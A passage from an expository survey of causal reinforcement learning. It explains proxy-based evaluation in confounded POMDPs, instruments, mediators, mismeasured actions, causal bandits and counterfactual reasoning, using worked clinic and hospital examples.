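Here zᵢ is the observation at step i in a particular history, and a capital Z indicates a vector or matrix of probabilities for all possible observations. W₀ has a similar form but uses an extra observation from before the first step. Inverting the first matrix in Wᵢ corresponds to solving the pair of equations in the clinic example. The analyst can estimate every probability in the formula from the old decision-maker's records. The average reward at step t is then the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability under the new policy.

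The method needs at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and the matrices must be invertible. With two possible observations, invertibility means that the previous observation must help predict the current one after every action. The method therefore fails if the environment draws the hidden state afresh at each step, because past observations then don't help predict the present one. Most of the bounding methods in the previous section need the opposite assumption, that hidden causes don't last, so an analyst who doesn't know whether the hidden cause persists can't safely use either approach.

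The matrices can be very large if each observation includes everything the learner sees. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore also consider a "decoupled" POMDP, which separates the visible part of the state from the hidden part and needs matrices only as large as the number of hidden states. They tested it on a synthetic medical problem where the hidden variables were the doctor's mood and the doctor's impression of the patient. They suggest that the text of the doctor's notes could provide proxies for both.

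With ten million simulated trajectories of four steps each, their estimate stayed accurate in a typical environment as they strengthened the confounding, while importance sampling became increasingly biased and eventually ranked the worse policy higher. They also searched for less favourable environments. In one, the matrices were nearly impossible to invert and the variance of their estimate rose. In another, importance sampling was unbiased despite the confounding.

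Their formula is hard to use with ordinary amounts of data. Bennett and Kallus (2021) show in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* that it amounts to an average over steps drawn independently of one another, so estimating it directly requires combining steps from different trajectories in an enormous number of ways. They replace it with an average over the recorded trajectories.

At each step, they solve a problem like the clinic's for a population in which the new policy chose all the earlier actions. The treatment bridges reweight the records to resemble this population, and the outcome bridges act like Q-functions. The analyst fits the treatment bridges from the first step to the last, then the outcome bridges from the last to the first, and combines both sets in a doubly robust estimate. *Proximal Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Studies* (2021) independently extended bridges to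 several treatment times, but for fixed courses of treatment rather than policies that respond to the patient.

The choice of proxies limits which policies an analyst can evaluate. If the proxies are the previous and current observations, the new policy can use only the current one. A policy that uses the last few observations requires an older observation as the action-side proxy, which will usually be weaker. Alternatively, the analyst can split the current observation into two parts that are independent given the hidden state. For example, a robot's logs might include readings from an expensive sensor that the deployed robot will lack. Those readings can serve as the action-side proxy, and the policy can use the rest of the observation.

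Bennett and Kallus tested the method on a sepsis simulator with three decisions per patient. For a random quarter of patients, the records listed no diabetes even if the patient had it, while the simulated physicians knew the true diagnosis. The new policy had a value of −2.275, worse than the physicians' −1.799. The table shows results from 50 datasets of 10,000 patients each.

| Method | Average estimate for the new policy | Typical error | How often it ranked the new policy as worse |
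|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | −1.261 | 1.02 | 0% |
| Proximal, best single setting | −2.370 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Proximal, automatic settings | −2.459 | 0.26 | 100% |

The automatic procedure ran the method with 81 settings, discarded estimates outside the range of observed rewards and took the median of the rest. The need for this procedure suggests that individual estimates can be very unstable. Bennett and Kallus also suggest that fitting the bridges one after another may carry errors from each step into the next. In their analysis, the variance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps if the bridges stay about the same size, and possibly faster if the equations become harder to solve at later steps.

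The simulator also has 2,880 true states but only 1,440 possible observations, so it doesn't meet the counting condition that Bennett and Kallus give as sufficient for bridges to exist. The result is encouraging but isn't a clean test of the theory.

Rawat describes several later methods for confounded POMDPs. In one, Uehara and colleagues look for a function of future observations whose average matches the value of the hidden state, and use the history as the other proxy. In another, Hong and colleagues use proxies to improve a policy as well as to evaluate it.

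### Learning a model under confounding

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use the formula of Tennenholtz and colleagues to learn a model for planning. They apply the proxy correction only to the rewards. They take the transition probabilities from the records uncorrected, so those probabilities still mix the effect of each treatment with the kinds of patients who received it.

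The test is a synthetic intensive-care problem that lasts nine hours, with four recorded health states, three treatment intensities and a fixed hidden risk level, either low or high. The policy learned with the correction had an average return about 1.4% higher than the policy learned without it. The corrected model also predicted the distribution of health states more accurately from the second step on.

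The method assumes that certain matrices relating hidden states to observations are invertible, which requires equal numbers of each. The example has eight hidden states (four health states times two risk levels) but only four observations, so the assumption can't hold. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the gain, though the gain may be real.

### Instruments and mediators

An instrument is a variable that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. Rawat describes a method by Liao, Fu and colleagues for MDPs with instruments. One example is admitting newborns to intensive care. Doctors admit the babies who seem most ill, and the records don't fully capture how ill they are. Travel time to a specialist hospital also affects who is admitted, and it can serve as an instrument if it affects health in no other way.

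Suppose that 60% of babies from nearby families are admitted and 95% do well, against 40% and 94% for babies from far away. (These numbers are invented.) Then

effect of admission = difference in outcomes / difference in admissions = 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05

This ratio is called the Wald estimator. A weak instrument makes the denominator small and the estimate noisy, just as weak proxies do. The estimate is also biased if families near specialist hospitals are richer or get better care in other ways.

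If a hidden cause changes how well the treatment works, even a valid instrument may identify a different effect from the one the analyst wants. Suppose that when the pharmacy near our clinic stays open late, physicians prescribe the drug to 30% of mild patients instead of 10%, and treat severe patients as usual. The Wald estimator then gives 0.10, the correct effect for mild patients, but the average effect across all patients is 0.15. Liao, Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the hidden cause adds the same amount to the next state whatever the action. Their method uses the instrument to estimate the transition function, then plans with that function.

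The front-door method instead uses a mediator, a recorded variable through which the action has all of its effect. Suppose the clinic's drug is a pill, and the records show who took it. Of the patients with a prescription, 80% take the pill, and 20% of those without one get it elsewhere. Recovery depends on severity and on taking the pill, at the same rates as before. In the records, 50% of patients with a prescription recover, compared with 77% of those without one.

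The analyst first compares patients who took the pill with patients who did not:

| | Took the pill | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| With a prescription | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Without a prescription | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| *Average of the two groups* | *0.70* | *0.55* |

Within each row, patients who took the pill and patients who didn't are equally ill, so the difference in their recovery rates is the effect of the pill. The two rows count equally in the average because physicians prescribe to half of all patients. The analyst then combines these averages with the effect of a prescription on taking the pill, which gives the correct recovery rate for each policy. If everyone got a prescription, 0.8 · 0.70 + 0.2 · 0.55 = 67% would recover, and if nobody did, 0.2 · 0.70 + 0.8 · 0.55 = 58% would. In an MDP, the analyst repeats this calculation for each state to get the transition probabilities, and then plans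 as usual.

The calculation assumes that severity affects who takes the pill only through the prescription. This is hard to believe because people who feel worse are probably more likely to take their medicine. The front-door method is more convincing when a machine controls the mediator, for example when a shop's software automatically follows up a promotion.

### When the recorded action is wrong

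Sometimes the hidden variable is the action itself. A nurse may chart a drug late, or a doctor may order a treatment that the patient never receives. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) estimates a policy's value when the records contain only an error-prone version of each action. It uses the next state as further evidence about the true action, because the next state depends on what was actually done.

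Suppose the records are wrong for 20% of patients who got the dose and 20% of those who did not. If we count a recorded dose as 1.33 and a recorded absence as −0.33, the average is about 0.8 · 1.33 − 0.2 · 0.33 = 1 for patients who got the dose and 0.2 · 1.33 − 0.8 · 0.33 = 0 for those who did not. These values correct for recording errors much as a bridge corrects for the errors of a lab test.

The analyst doesn't know the error rate in advance, so Bian and colleagues infer it from the recorded action, the reward and the next state. All three variables must depend on the true action but be independent of one another given the state and the true action. Their algorithm starts with a guess of the probability that each action took place, fits models of the three variables using those probabilities as weights, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and repeats. An action must also be more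 likely to be recorded when it really occurred, because otherwise the algorithm could not determine which of the two groups it found is the treated one.

Bian and colleagues ran simulations in three environments, with 50 trajectories of 50 steps and error rates from 5% to 30%. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 91% to 98% of runs, while methods that treated the recorded actions as correct were biased. One environment was CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. They modified it so that one of the two actions shifted every component of the next state and raised the reward, which makes the true action much easier to infer.

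They also studied 500 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, each with 20 decisions about whether to give intravenous fluid. The outcome was a discounted total of SOFA scores, which measure organ failure, so lower is better.

| Policy | Trusting the records | Allowing for hidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) |
| Give fluid if SOFA is 3 or more | 66.9 (64.3 to 69.6) | 65.9 (64.3 to 67.5) |
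| Never give fluid | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

The new method clearly favours always giving fluid, but I would not rely on this ranking. SOFA scores summarise the same kinds of organ measurements that the state contains, so the reward and the next state are unlikely to be independent. Although the method corrects for errors in the treatment records, it still assumes that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

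### What each method asks an analyst to believe

| Method | What the records must contain | What the analyst must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Two proxies | One variable related to the action and one to the outcome | They reflect all relevant variation in the hidden cause, and neither opens another route between action and outcome |
| Past and current observations | A series of observations of the hidden state | The hidden state lasts from step to step, and different states produce different observations |
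| Instrument | Something that shifts the action | It affects the outcome only through the action, shares no hidden cause with the outcome, and the effect does not vary with the hidden cause |
| Mediator | The step through which the action works | The action has no other effect, and the hidden cause affects the mediator only through the action |
| Hidden action | A noisy record of the action | The recorded action, reward and next state are independent given the state and the true action, and there is no hidden confounder |

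Rawat compared instruments, mediators and proxies in a simulation of a shop deciding when to offer promotions. The simulation satisfied the assumptions of all three methods. With 2,000 trajectories, the front-door estimate, which uses mediators, had essentially no bias. The proximal estimate, which uses proxies, and the instrumental estimate had little bias, but the instrumental one was noisier. The ordinary estimate became more biased as the confounding grew. These results show how the methods behave when their assumptions are true. In practice, an analyst usually has to choose a method by judging which assumptions are most plausible.

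An analyst can check only some of these assumptions against data. The data can show whether an instrument shifts the action, or whether last month's test predicts this month's, but not whether travel time affects health other than through the action. An estimated recovery rate above 1, or outside the worst-case bounds from the same records, suggests that an assumption is false or the sample is too small. A clear disagreement between two of these methods, where the records allow both, is also a warning. Agreement is more reassuring when the methods rely on different assumptions, as an instrument and a pair of proxies do.

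## Choosing what to change by experiment

If the clinic doubts the assumptions behind instruments and proxies, it can run a trial instead. A trial of a single drug only has to compare giving it with withholding it, but the number of possible trials grows quickly when there are many things to change, such as the dose, the diet and the physician. A causal diagram can show which of these trials are redundant and which can't be the best.

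A causal bandit is a bandit problem whose arms are interventions on variables in a causal diagram. After each trial, the learner sees the reward and the values of the variables it did not set, so one trial can provide information about several arms.

### One trial, several arms

*Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) introduced the problem with the example of a farmer. Temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture affect her crop, and she can control at most one of them each season. She has seven arms, because she can set one of the three variables high or low, or leave them all alone. The variables she does not control vary on their own, and she records their values.

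Suppose she leaves everything alone and the season turns out warm, rich in the nutrient and dry. If the three variables are independent causes of the yield, this season tells her as much about heating the field as a season in which she used heat lamps. It tells her just as much about adding the nutrient and about keeping the soil dry. In symbols, P(Y | do(Xᵢ = x)) = P(Y | Xᵢ = x). Lattimore and colleagues call this case the parallel bandit. Their algorithm has a budget of T rounds:

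1. For the first T/2 rounds, set nothing and record everything. Estimate each arm's reward from the rounds in which its variable happened to take the right value.
2. Find the arms whose values rarely occurred.
3. Divide the other T/2 rounds equally among those arms.
4. Recommend the arm with the highest estimated reward.

With 50 variables that are each on half the time, there are 100 arms, one for each way to set a single variable. If T is 400, the 200 rounds of watching provide about 100 observations of each arm, while using all 400 rounds to try the arms separately would provide about four.

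The difficulty of a problem depends on how many variables have a rare value. Let qᵢ be the probability that variable i is on when nobody sets it, and let m(q) be the smallest integer τ ≥ 2 such that at most τ variables have a value that occurs less than 1/τ of the time. If all 50 variables are balanced, m(q) = 2. If five are on only 1% of the time and the rest are balanced, m(q) = 5. If none is ever on when nobody sets it, m(q) = 50.

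This number works as an effective number of arms. The common values each turn up in at least about T/(2m) of the rounds of watching, and the second phase can give each rare value about T/(2m) rounds too. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the best arm and the recommended one is at most of order

√( (m/T) · log(NT/m) )

where N is the number of variables. They also prove that no method can improve on √(m/T) in the worst case, apart from constants. A method that ignores the diagram can only guarantee √(N/T). With 50 balanced variables, √2 replaces √50, which makes the guarantee five times better. Equivalently, the farmer would need about 25 times fewer seasons for the same guarantee, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

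One weakness of the algorithm is that it does not use the rewards to choose what to try next. Rawat compared it with successive rejects, a method that does not use the diagram but drops the worst-looking arms in stages. The test had 50 variables and 400 rounds, and the best arm's reward was 0.3 higher than every other arm's. With only two variables that never came on by themselves, the causal algorithm's average loss was 0.000, against 0.168 for successive rejects. With 48 such variables, the losses were 0.263 and 0.164, and the causal algorithm recommended the right arm only about 12% of the time. Lattimore and colleagues found the same pattern and suggested dropping bad arms during the second phase.

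In other diagrams, watching may be the wrong way to share information between arms. Suppose each variable in a chain of N copies the one before it, the last affects the reward, and all are normally off. Watching gives no information about the effect of switching any of them on. But switching on the first variable switches on all the others, so it tests all N "on" arms at once.

For general diagrams, Lattimore and colleagues choose the mixture of interventions in advance and use every trial to estimate every arm. A trial's weight for arm a is

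P(values of the reward's direct causes | a) / P(the same values | the mixture)

The method uses importance weighting, with the mixture of interventions as the behaviour policy. It chooses the mixture that minimises the largest average weight any arm can have under its own intervention, and discards trials with very large weights, which adds some bias but reduces the noise. However, the experimenter has to know beforehand how each intervention changes the reward's direct causes. An earlier trial with a different outcome might have measured these changes, but often nobody has measured them.

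### Simple and cumulative regret

The results above concern simple regret, the expected gap in reward between the best arm and the arm the learner recommends at the end. Simple regret suits a trial with a fixed budget, after which the clinic will adopt one treatment. Cumulative regret adds up the losses during the trial, which matter if the patients in the trial count as much as those who come later.

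An algorithm can be excellent by one measure and poor by the other. In Rawat's simulation, doing nothing loses 0.3 per round, so the 200 observation rounds alone lose 60. Doubling the budget would double this loss, no matter how early the best arm became obvious.

Converting low cumulative regret into low simple regret is easier. *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (2023) uses a standard method: the learner runs an algorithm with low cumulative regret, then picks one of its rounds at random and chooses the arm it played in that round. The expected simple regret is the cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds, so a total loss of 20 over 1,000 rounds becomes an expected loss of 0.02. Given this conversion, Lattimore and colleagues' claim that results on cumulative regret cannot guarantee low simple regret seems too strong. But a method designed for simple regret can do much better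 when the best arm is clearly better than the others. In Lattimore and colleagues' simulations with a fixed gap, simple regret eventually fell exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Where to intervene

The farmer can control only one variable at a time. Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, showed that when someone can control several, controlling more of them can make the outcome worse.

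Suppose a hospital has two equally common types of patient, 0 and 1, and two drugs, also numbered 0 and 1. Patients recover if the number of their drug differs from the number of their type. The nurse can tell the types apart but does not record them. Under protocol 0 the nurse gives the drug with the same number as the patient's type, and under protocol 1 the other drug. Let U be the type, X1 the protocol, X2 the drug and Y recovery:

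X2 = X1 xor U

Y = X2 xor U

where "xor" gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Substituting the first line into the second gives Y = X1, because the two U's cancel. The hospital's options therefore compare as follows:

| Intervention | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Set the protocol to 1 | 1 |
| Set the protocol to 0 | 0 |
| Set the drug to 0 or to 1 | 0.5 |
| Set both the protocol and the drug | 0.5 |

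Setting the drug directly overrides the nurse, so what the nurse knew about the patient goes unused. A bandit algorithm that always sets both variables never plays the best arm, however long it runs, and its average recovery rate is 50 percentage points lower than that arm's.

The opposite strategy is to try every possible intervention, setting each variable to one of its values or leaving it alone. This will eventually find the best arm, but n binary variables have 3ⁿ combinations, which is 9 for two variables and 59,049 for ten. *Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (2019) proves a lower bound that explains why this approach can have very large cumulative regret.

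Lee and Bareinboim use the diagram to shorten the list in two steps. First, they keep only the *minimal intervention sets*, which are sets of variables with no redundant members. Setting both the protocol and the drug is redundant, because the protocol affects the outcome only through the drug. Second, they keep only the minimal sets that are *possibly optimal*. A minimal set is possibly optimal if, in at least one model that fits the diagram, its best setting beats the best setting of every other minimal set.

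In the hospital's diagram, the possibly optimal sets are the protocol alone and the drug alone. Setting the drug would be better if, for example, drug 1 cured everyone regardless of type. Doing nothing is never better than the best protocol, since it amounts to a mixture of protocols. In other diagrams, doing nothing can be the best arm. For example, if physicians already choose the right drug for each patient using something they don't record, intervening on the drug can only make things worse.

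To find the possibly optimal sets, Lee and Bareinboim proceed as follows:

1. Keep only the variables that can affect the reward, and start a group that contains just the reward.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the group, and everything that the group's members affect. Repeat until the group stops growing.
3. Take the direct causes of the group that lie outside it. This set, which they call the interventional border, is possibly optimal.
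4. Choose some variables, delete all arrows into them, as an intervention would, and repeat the first three steps. Doing this for every choice of variables yields all the possibly optimal sets and no others.

Hidden causes may coordinate the variables inside the group in a useful way, as they do through the nurse, and an intervention could destroy that coordination. No hidden cause connects the border to the group, so setting the border to its best values is at least as good as leaving it alone.

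In the hospital example, the group starts with recovery and expands to include the drug, because the patient's type affects both. The border is then the protocol. Deleting the arrows into the drug removes the hidden connection between the drug and recovery, so the group contains only recovery and the border is the drug. If the reward shares no hidden cause with any variable that affects it, the only possibly optimal set is the set of all its direct causes.

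Their algorithm avoids examining every choice in step 4. For one diagram with five variables besides the reward, it examined four versions instead of 32.

They tested the method with standard bandit algorithms. An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the arm gets more trials. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm, given the results so far, and plays the arm with the highest draw. The table shows average cumulative regret over 300 runs, with the number of arms in brackets.

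| Arms considered | No hidden causes, 1,000 rounds | Noisy version of the hospital, 1,000 rounds | Five variables, two hidden causes, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly optimal sets | 3.0 (4) | 16.1 (4) | 91.4 (16) |
| All minimal sets | 48.0 (49) | 21.4 (5) | 472.4 (75) |
| Every combination | 72 (81) | 42.9 (9) | 1,469.0 (243) |
| All variables at once | 12 (16) | 272.1 (4) | 2,784.8 (32) |

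The first column is for a UCB algorithm and the other two are for Thompson sampling. Setting all variables at once works when there are no hidden causes, but in the other two tasks it never plays the best arm. Otherwise, regret is lower almost entirely because there are fewer bad arms to try. In the last task, trying every combination means trying 242 inferior arms instead of 15, and both the number of inferior arms and the regret are about 16 times as high. In the simulations, the learner has the correct diagram, and the two tasks with hidden causes use xor functions like the hospital's, which make overriding a variable especially harmful.

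Sometimes an experimenter cannot control every variable in a possibly optimal set. *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) gives an example in which diet affects cholesterol, cholesterol affects heart failure, and a hidden cause affects both diet and heart failure. A physician who could set cholesterol directly would have no reason to experiment with diet, but since that is impossible, diet is worth testing.

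Crossing out every set that contains cholesterol would therefore leave too few options. The solution is to remove cholesterol from the diagram, draw an arrow from diet to heart failure in its place, and search again for the sets that could be optimal. The physician should still record cholesterol, because the front-door method can then estimate the effect of each diet from patients whose diet nobody changed. Lee and Bareinboim use such connections between arms to speed up the bandit algorithm further.

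### Interventions that respond to the patient

The interventions discussed so far set a variable to a constant, whereas a physician usually chooses a treatment after seeing test results. Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits*, study conditional interventions, in which a rule sets one variable based on others that the learner has already observed. They assume that the learner can change only one variable, that there are no hidden common causes, and that the rule can use everything that affects the variable it sets.

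Suppose a clinic's booking system influences which doctor a patient sees, and the doctor influences both the drug and the exercise advice. The drug and the advice are worth testing because they directly affect recovery. The doctor is worth testing too, since a change of doctor can alter both at once. The booking system isn't worth testing, because it affects recovery only through the choice of doctor, and a rule that assigns doctors can use any information the booking system has.

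In general, a variable is worth testing if it is a direct cause of the reward, or if two paths lead from it to two different direct causes and share only their starting point. Simoes and colleagues prove that these variables form the smallest set that always contains the best variable to change.

Their algorithm finds the set by working backwards through the diagram. It labels each direct cause of the reward with its own name. Any other variable gets its children's label if they all have the same one. If its children have different labels, the algorithm adds it to the set and gives it a label of its own. At the clinic, the doctor's children have the labels "drug" and "advice", so the algorithm adds the doctor. The booking system's only labelled child is the doctor, so the algorithm does not add it. The running time is proportional to the number of variables plus the number of arrows.

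In random diagrams with 500 variables, the set contained on average 17% of the variables that could affect the reward when each variable had about two connections, and 77% when each had about eleven. Diagrams of real systems tend to have few connections, and the method removed over 90% of the candidates in some of the largest ones. In three smaller diagrams from a public repository, a UCB algorithm that chose only among the remaining variables was faster at finding good ones to change.

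### When nobody knows the diagram

All of these methods need a diagram. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) proves that, without one, finding the reward's direct causes, called its parents, can conflict with keeping regret low. This is a drawback of finding the parents first and then experimenting only on them. That plan seems sensible when there are no hidden variables, because setting all the parents to their best values is then optimal.

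The construction is easiest to follow when the reward has one parent. Suppose there are several on-off variables, all off by default, and the learner can set one at a time. Switching on X1 switches on all the others, and the reward is then 1. Switching on any other variable leaves the rest off, and the reward is 0. Once the learner has found that X1 works, it can keep switching X1 on and lose nothing more. But it can't tell whether X1 produces the reward directly or through one of the other variables. To find out, it has to switch those on separately, and it loses a reward each time.

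In the general version, the reward has k parents and the learner can set k variables at a time. By the theorem, if a policy's probability of naming the wrong parents after T rounds falls at least as fast as exp(−T^α), up to a constant, then its worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to T^α. Trying all actions equally often achieves α = 1, so any policy that identifies the parents that fast has worst-case regret proportional to T.

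The example is deliberately degenerate, as the paper acknowledges. If every variable took each of its values with some minimum probability, whatever the values of its causes, a learner could keep playing the best action and still see the other variables change. It would gradually learn which of them matter without losing reward, and the conflict might be weaker. The theorem therefore shows that the two goals can conflict, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests.

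Their other results concern how low regret can be without a diagram. Suppose there are n variables with ℓ possible values each, the reward has k parents, and the learner can set up to m variables at a time. If m is at least k, the worst-case regret of any method is at least of order

√( T · max[ (ℓ − 1)ᵏ · C(n, k)/C(m, k), ℓᵏ ] )

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of n. If m is smaller than k, no method can improve on a standard algorithm that tries every way of setting m variables, apart from constants and logarithms, as long as ℓ is not small compared with k.

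These bounds hold even if the learner knows how all the variables except the reward affect one another. If the learner can set every variable, the bound becomes √(Tℓᵏ), which a method without a diagram can match up to logarithmic factors. A learner who knew the parents and ran a standard algorithm on them would have the same guarantee.

The lower bound is consistent with the gains in the parallel bandit because it comes from a world in which each variable stays at one value unless someone sets it. Observing without intervening then reveals nothing, as in a parallel bandit with m(q) = N. Knowing the diagram helps most when the variables vary on their own.

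The algorithm that matches the bound draws a random sample of actions and runs UCB on the sample, without trying to identify the parents. This works because every action that sets the parents to their best values is optimal, whatever it does to the other variables. For example, with eight variables that take three values each, one parent, and a learner who can set six variables at a time, there are 20,412 possible actions. Standard UCB can't try each of them once in 10,000 rounds. A random action includes the parent with probability 6/8 and, if it does, gives it the best value with probability 1/3, so a quarter of all actions are optimal. For 10,000 rounds, the algorithm samples about 18 actions, and the chance that none of them is optimal is about 0.6%.

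In experiments with these numbers, Shahverdikondori and colleagues found that their methods had less than a twentieth of the regret of either standard UCB or the method from *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning*, which finds the parents first. The setting was relatively favourable to the parent-first method because there was only one parent to find.

However, the versions they tested differ from the ones in the theorems. The tested versions credit each reward to every action that fits the values observed in that round, including values the learner did not set, which can introduce confounding. The authors acknowledge that this change can increase regret in some problems, though it helped on average in their random test problems.

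A learner that doesn't know the number of parents can't achieve the best possible regret for every number. If it can set every variable, the product of its worst-case regrets for k₁ parents and for a larger number k₂ must be at least of order T · ℓ^k₂. Suppose each variable has three values. Ignoring constants, the best possible regrets for one parent and for three parents have a product of 9T, but the product for any single method must be at least 27T. A method that achieves the best possible regret for one parent therefore has at least three times the best possible regret when there are three.

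All of this depends on the assumption that there are no hidden variables. At the hospital with the two drugs, the reward's only observed parent is the drug, and setting it cures half of the patients. The random-sampling algorithm always sets as many variables as it can, so if it could set two, it would never leave the choice of drug to the nurse. Shahverdikondori and colleagues cite work by Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu showing that a learner that doesn't know the diagram can find the possibly optimal sets by discovering only part of it.

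### Starting an experiment from confounded records

A clinic that begins a trial usually already has records, and using them carelessly can be worse than ignoring them. At the one-visit clinic, the recorded recovery rates were 0.54 with the drug and 0.75 without it, but the true rates are 0.70 and 0.55. Suppose a program counts these records as trial results and always chooses the treatment with the higher average. It withholds the drug, and as new results come in, the average without the drug falls from 0.75 towards 0.55. This average stays above the drug's 0.54, so the program never tries the drug and loses 15 recoveries per 100 patients.

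The bounds from the earlier section offer a safer way to use the records. Without further assumptions, their upper ends are 0.77 with the drug and 0.875 without it, and a UCB algorithm can use these as caps on its optimistic estimates:

estimate for a = the smaller of (trial average + margin) and (upper bound from the records)

For the best arm, both of these quantities are at least as high as its true reward, with high probability. If another arm's cap is below the best arm's true reward, its estimate will almost never be the highest, so the algorithm will almost never try it. Lee and Bareinboim credit Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) with the idea of starting a bandit algorithm from causal bounds.

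At this clinic, the caps help little. Both are above 0.70, the true cure rate with the drug, so the algorithm has to try both options. The caps would help more if the trial included a new drug that isn't in the records and cures 90% of patients. The caps for the two old options, 0.77 and 0.875, are below 0.90, so nearly every patient would get the new drug.

Bounds this wide can't rule out one recorded treatment in favour of another before the trial starts. Stronger assumptions can narrow them enough to do so, but may rule out the better treatment. If the clinic assumed that hidden causes changed the odds of treatment by a factor of at most 1.5, the sharper bounds from the earlier section would put the recovery rate at no more than 0.62 with the drug and at least 0.69 without it. If it trusted these figures, the clinic would drop the drug before the trial, even though the drug is the better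 treatment.

In this case, the wrong assumption does less harm with capping than with elimination. The algorithm would begin by withholding the drug, but the trial average would fall towards 0.55. Once the optimistic estimate for withholding fell below 0.62, the algorithm would try the drug. The clinic would also notice that the trial average was below the supposed minimum of 0.69, which would show that its assumption was wrong.

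### Sequences of decisions

Bareinboim and colleagues call this combination of records and trials causal offline-to-online learning, and extend it from bandits to dynamic treatment regimes. The two-visit clinic shows what the records can add. Suppose that nobody recorded severity, but the clinic knows that its physicians tossed a coin at the first visit. The bounds for the four fixed plans are then:

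| Drug given at | Bounds from the records | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both visits | 0.20 to 0.86 | 0.78 |
| First visit only | 0.51 to 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Second visit only | 0.34 to 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Neither visit | 0.24 to 0.90 | 0.45 |

Treating only at the second visit has a cap of 0.68, below the 0.78 from treating at both visits, so a capped UCB algorithm would almost never try it. The other three plans still need testing, including the worst one, which has the highest cap.

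If the clinic records severity during the trial, the second decision can also depend on whether the patient is severe or mild, which gives eight possible plans. A patient who gets the first dose, is mild at the second visit and gets another dose has followed two of these plans. The two differ only in the second decision for severe patients, so one trial tests both.

This sharing becomes essential as plans get longer. With ten visits, and two possible conditions and two treatments at each, there are about a million plans that respond to the current condition, but only 40 combinations of visit, condition and treatment. If the current condition is a Markov state, a learner can estimate what follows each combination and compute the value of every plan with the Bellman equation. If the hidden causes also do not last from one visit to the next, the learner can use records to put caps on individual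 Q-values, for example through the causal Bellman equation.

The number of actions can also be a problem in an MDP. Suppose a patient in intensive care can receive ten treatments, and the staff can set each one on, set it off, or follow their usual routine. In each state there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible interventions. If the treatments affect the patient's next state and reward only through blood pressure and oxygen level, each recorded as adequate or not, the learner can pool its trials into four groups per state. This also requires that no hidden cause affects both those measurements and the next state or reward.

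Even with pooling, the learner must know how each of the 59,049 interventions changes blood pressure and oxygen. Lattimore and colleagues' method for general diagrams assumes that the learner already knows the corresponding probabilities. Without them, pooling may lose most of its benefit, unless the diagram also shows that each treatment affects only one of the two measurements or that some treatments work independently.

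Choosing where to intervene is harder in an MDP than in a bandit, because an intervention with a poor immediate reward may lead to a better state. A set of variables that is never optimal to intervene on for the immediate reward may therefore be optimal for the return. One could apply Lee and Bareinboim's procedure to a diagram of the whole sequence, with the return as the reward variable. But with five binary variables over ten steps, the diagram would have 50 variables and about 7 × 10²³ possible interventions, even counting only those that set variables to constants.

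Policies that respond to the state also require choosing what to observe before setting each variable. Bareinboim and colleagues use the term "mixed policy learning" for the general problem of whether and where to intervene. According to Simoes and colleagues, Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 work on this problem provides rules for comparing some choices of what to set and observe, but not a complete description of the choices that can be optimal.

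## Asking what would have happened under another action

The clinic's compensation case, in which a patient went without the drug and did not recover, belongs to Pearl's counterfactual level. Schulte and Poupart split this level into two kinds of question. A what-if question uses only what the agent knew when it acted, as in "What if I had shot instead of passing?" A hindsight question also uses the outcome, as in "I failed to score. What if I had shot?"

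Under observation-equivalence, an agent can answer the what-if question with ordinary conditional probabilities, by looking at how often shots from the same state led to goals. The hindsight question is harder because the failure is evidence about the unrecorded circumstances of that attack, and an MDP does not specify how those circumstances would have affected a shot.

### Two models of one MDP

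Suppose that actions a and b each succeed half the time, depending on a hidden coin toss. Here are two possible models:

| Coin | Action a | Action b, shared luck | Action b, opposite luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Tails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Both models give the same MDP. But if an agent has just failed with a, the coin must have landed tails, so the chance that b would have worked is 0 in the shared-luck model and 1 in the opposite-luck model. If every attempt comes with a new toss, no experiment can distinguish the models, because we see the result of only one action per toss.

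To compute a counterfactual from a structural causal model, one takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise, meaning the background variables, from what happened.
2. Change the action.
3. Predict the outcome with the new action and the inferred noise.

A severely ill patient at the one-visit clinic did not get the drug and did not recover. Among severe patients, 30% recover without the drug and 50% with it. Suppose each patient has a random number U between 0 and 1, and recovers without the drug if U is below 0.3 and with it if U is below 0.5. This patient did not recover, so their U was between 0.3 and 1. With the drug, they would have recovered if U was below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

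Suppose instead that patients recover on the drug if U is *above* 0.5. The recovery rates are the same as before, but the answer becomes 0.5/0.7, or 71%. These two figures are the lowest and highest that any model with these recovery rates can give. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, note that a malpractice claim requires showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the substandard care. If a court asked whether the drug would more likely than not have worked, the clinic's data would be consistent with either yes or no.

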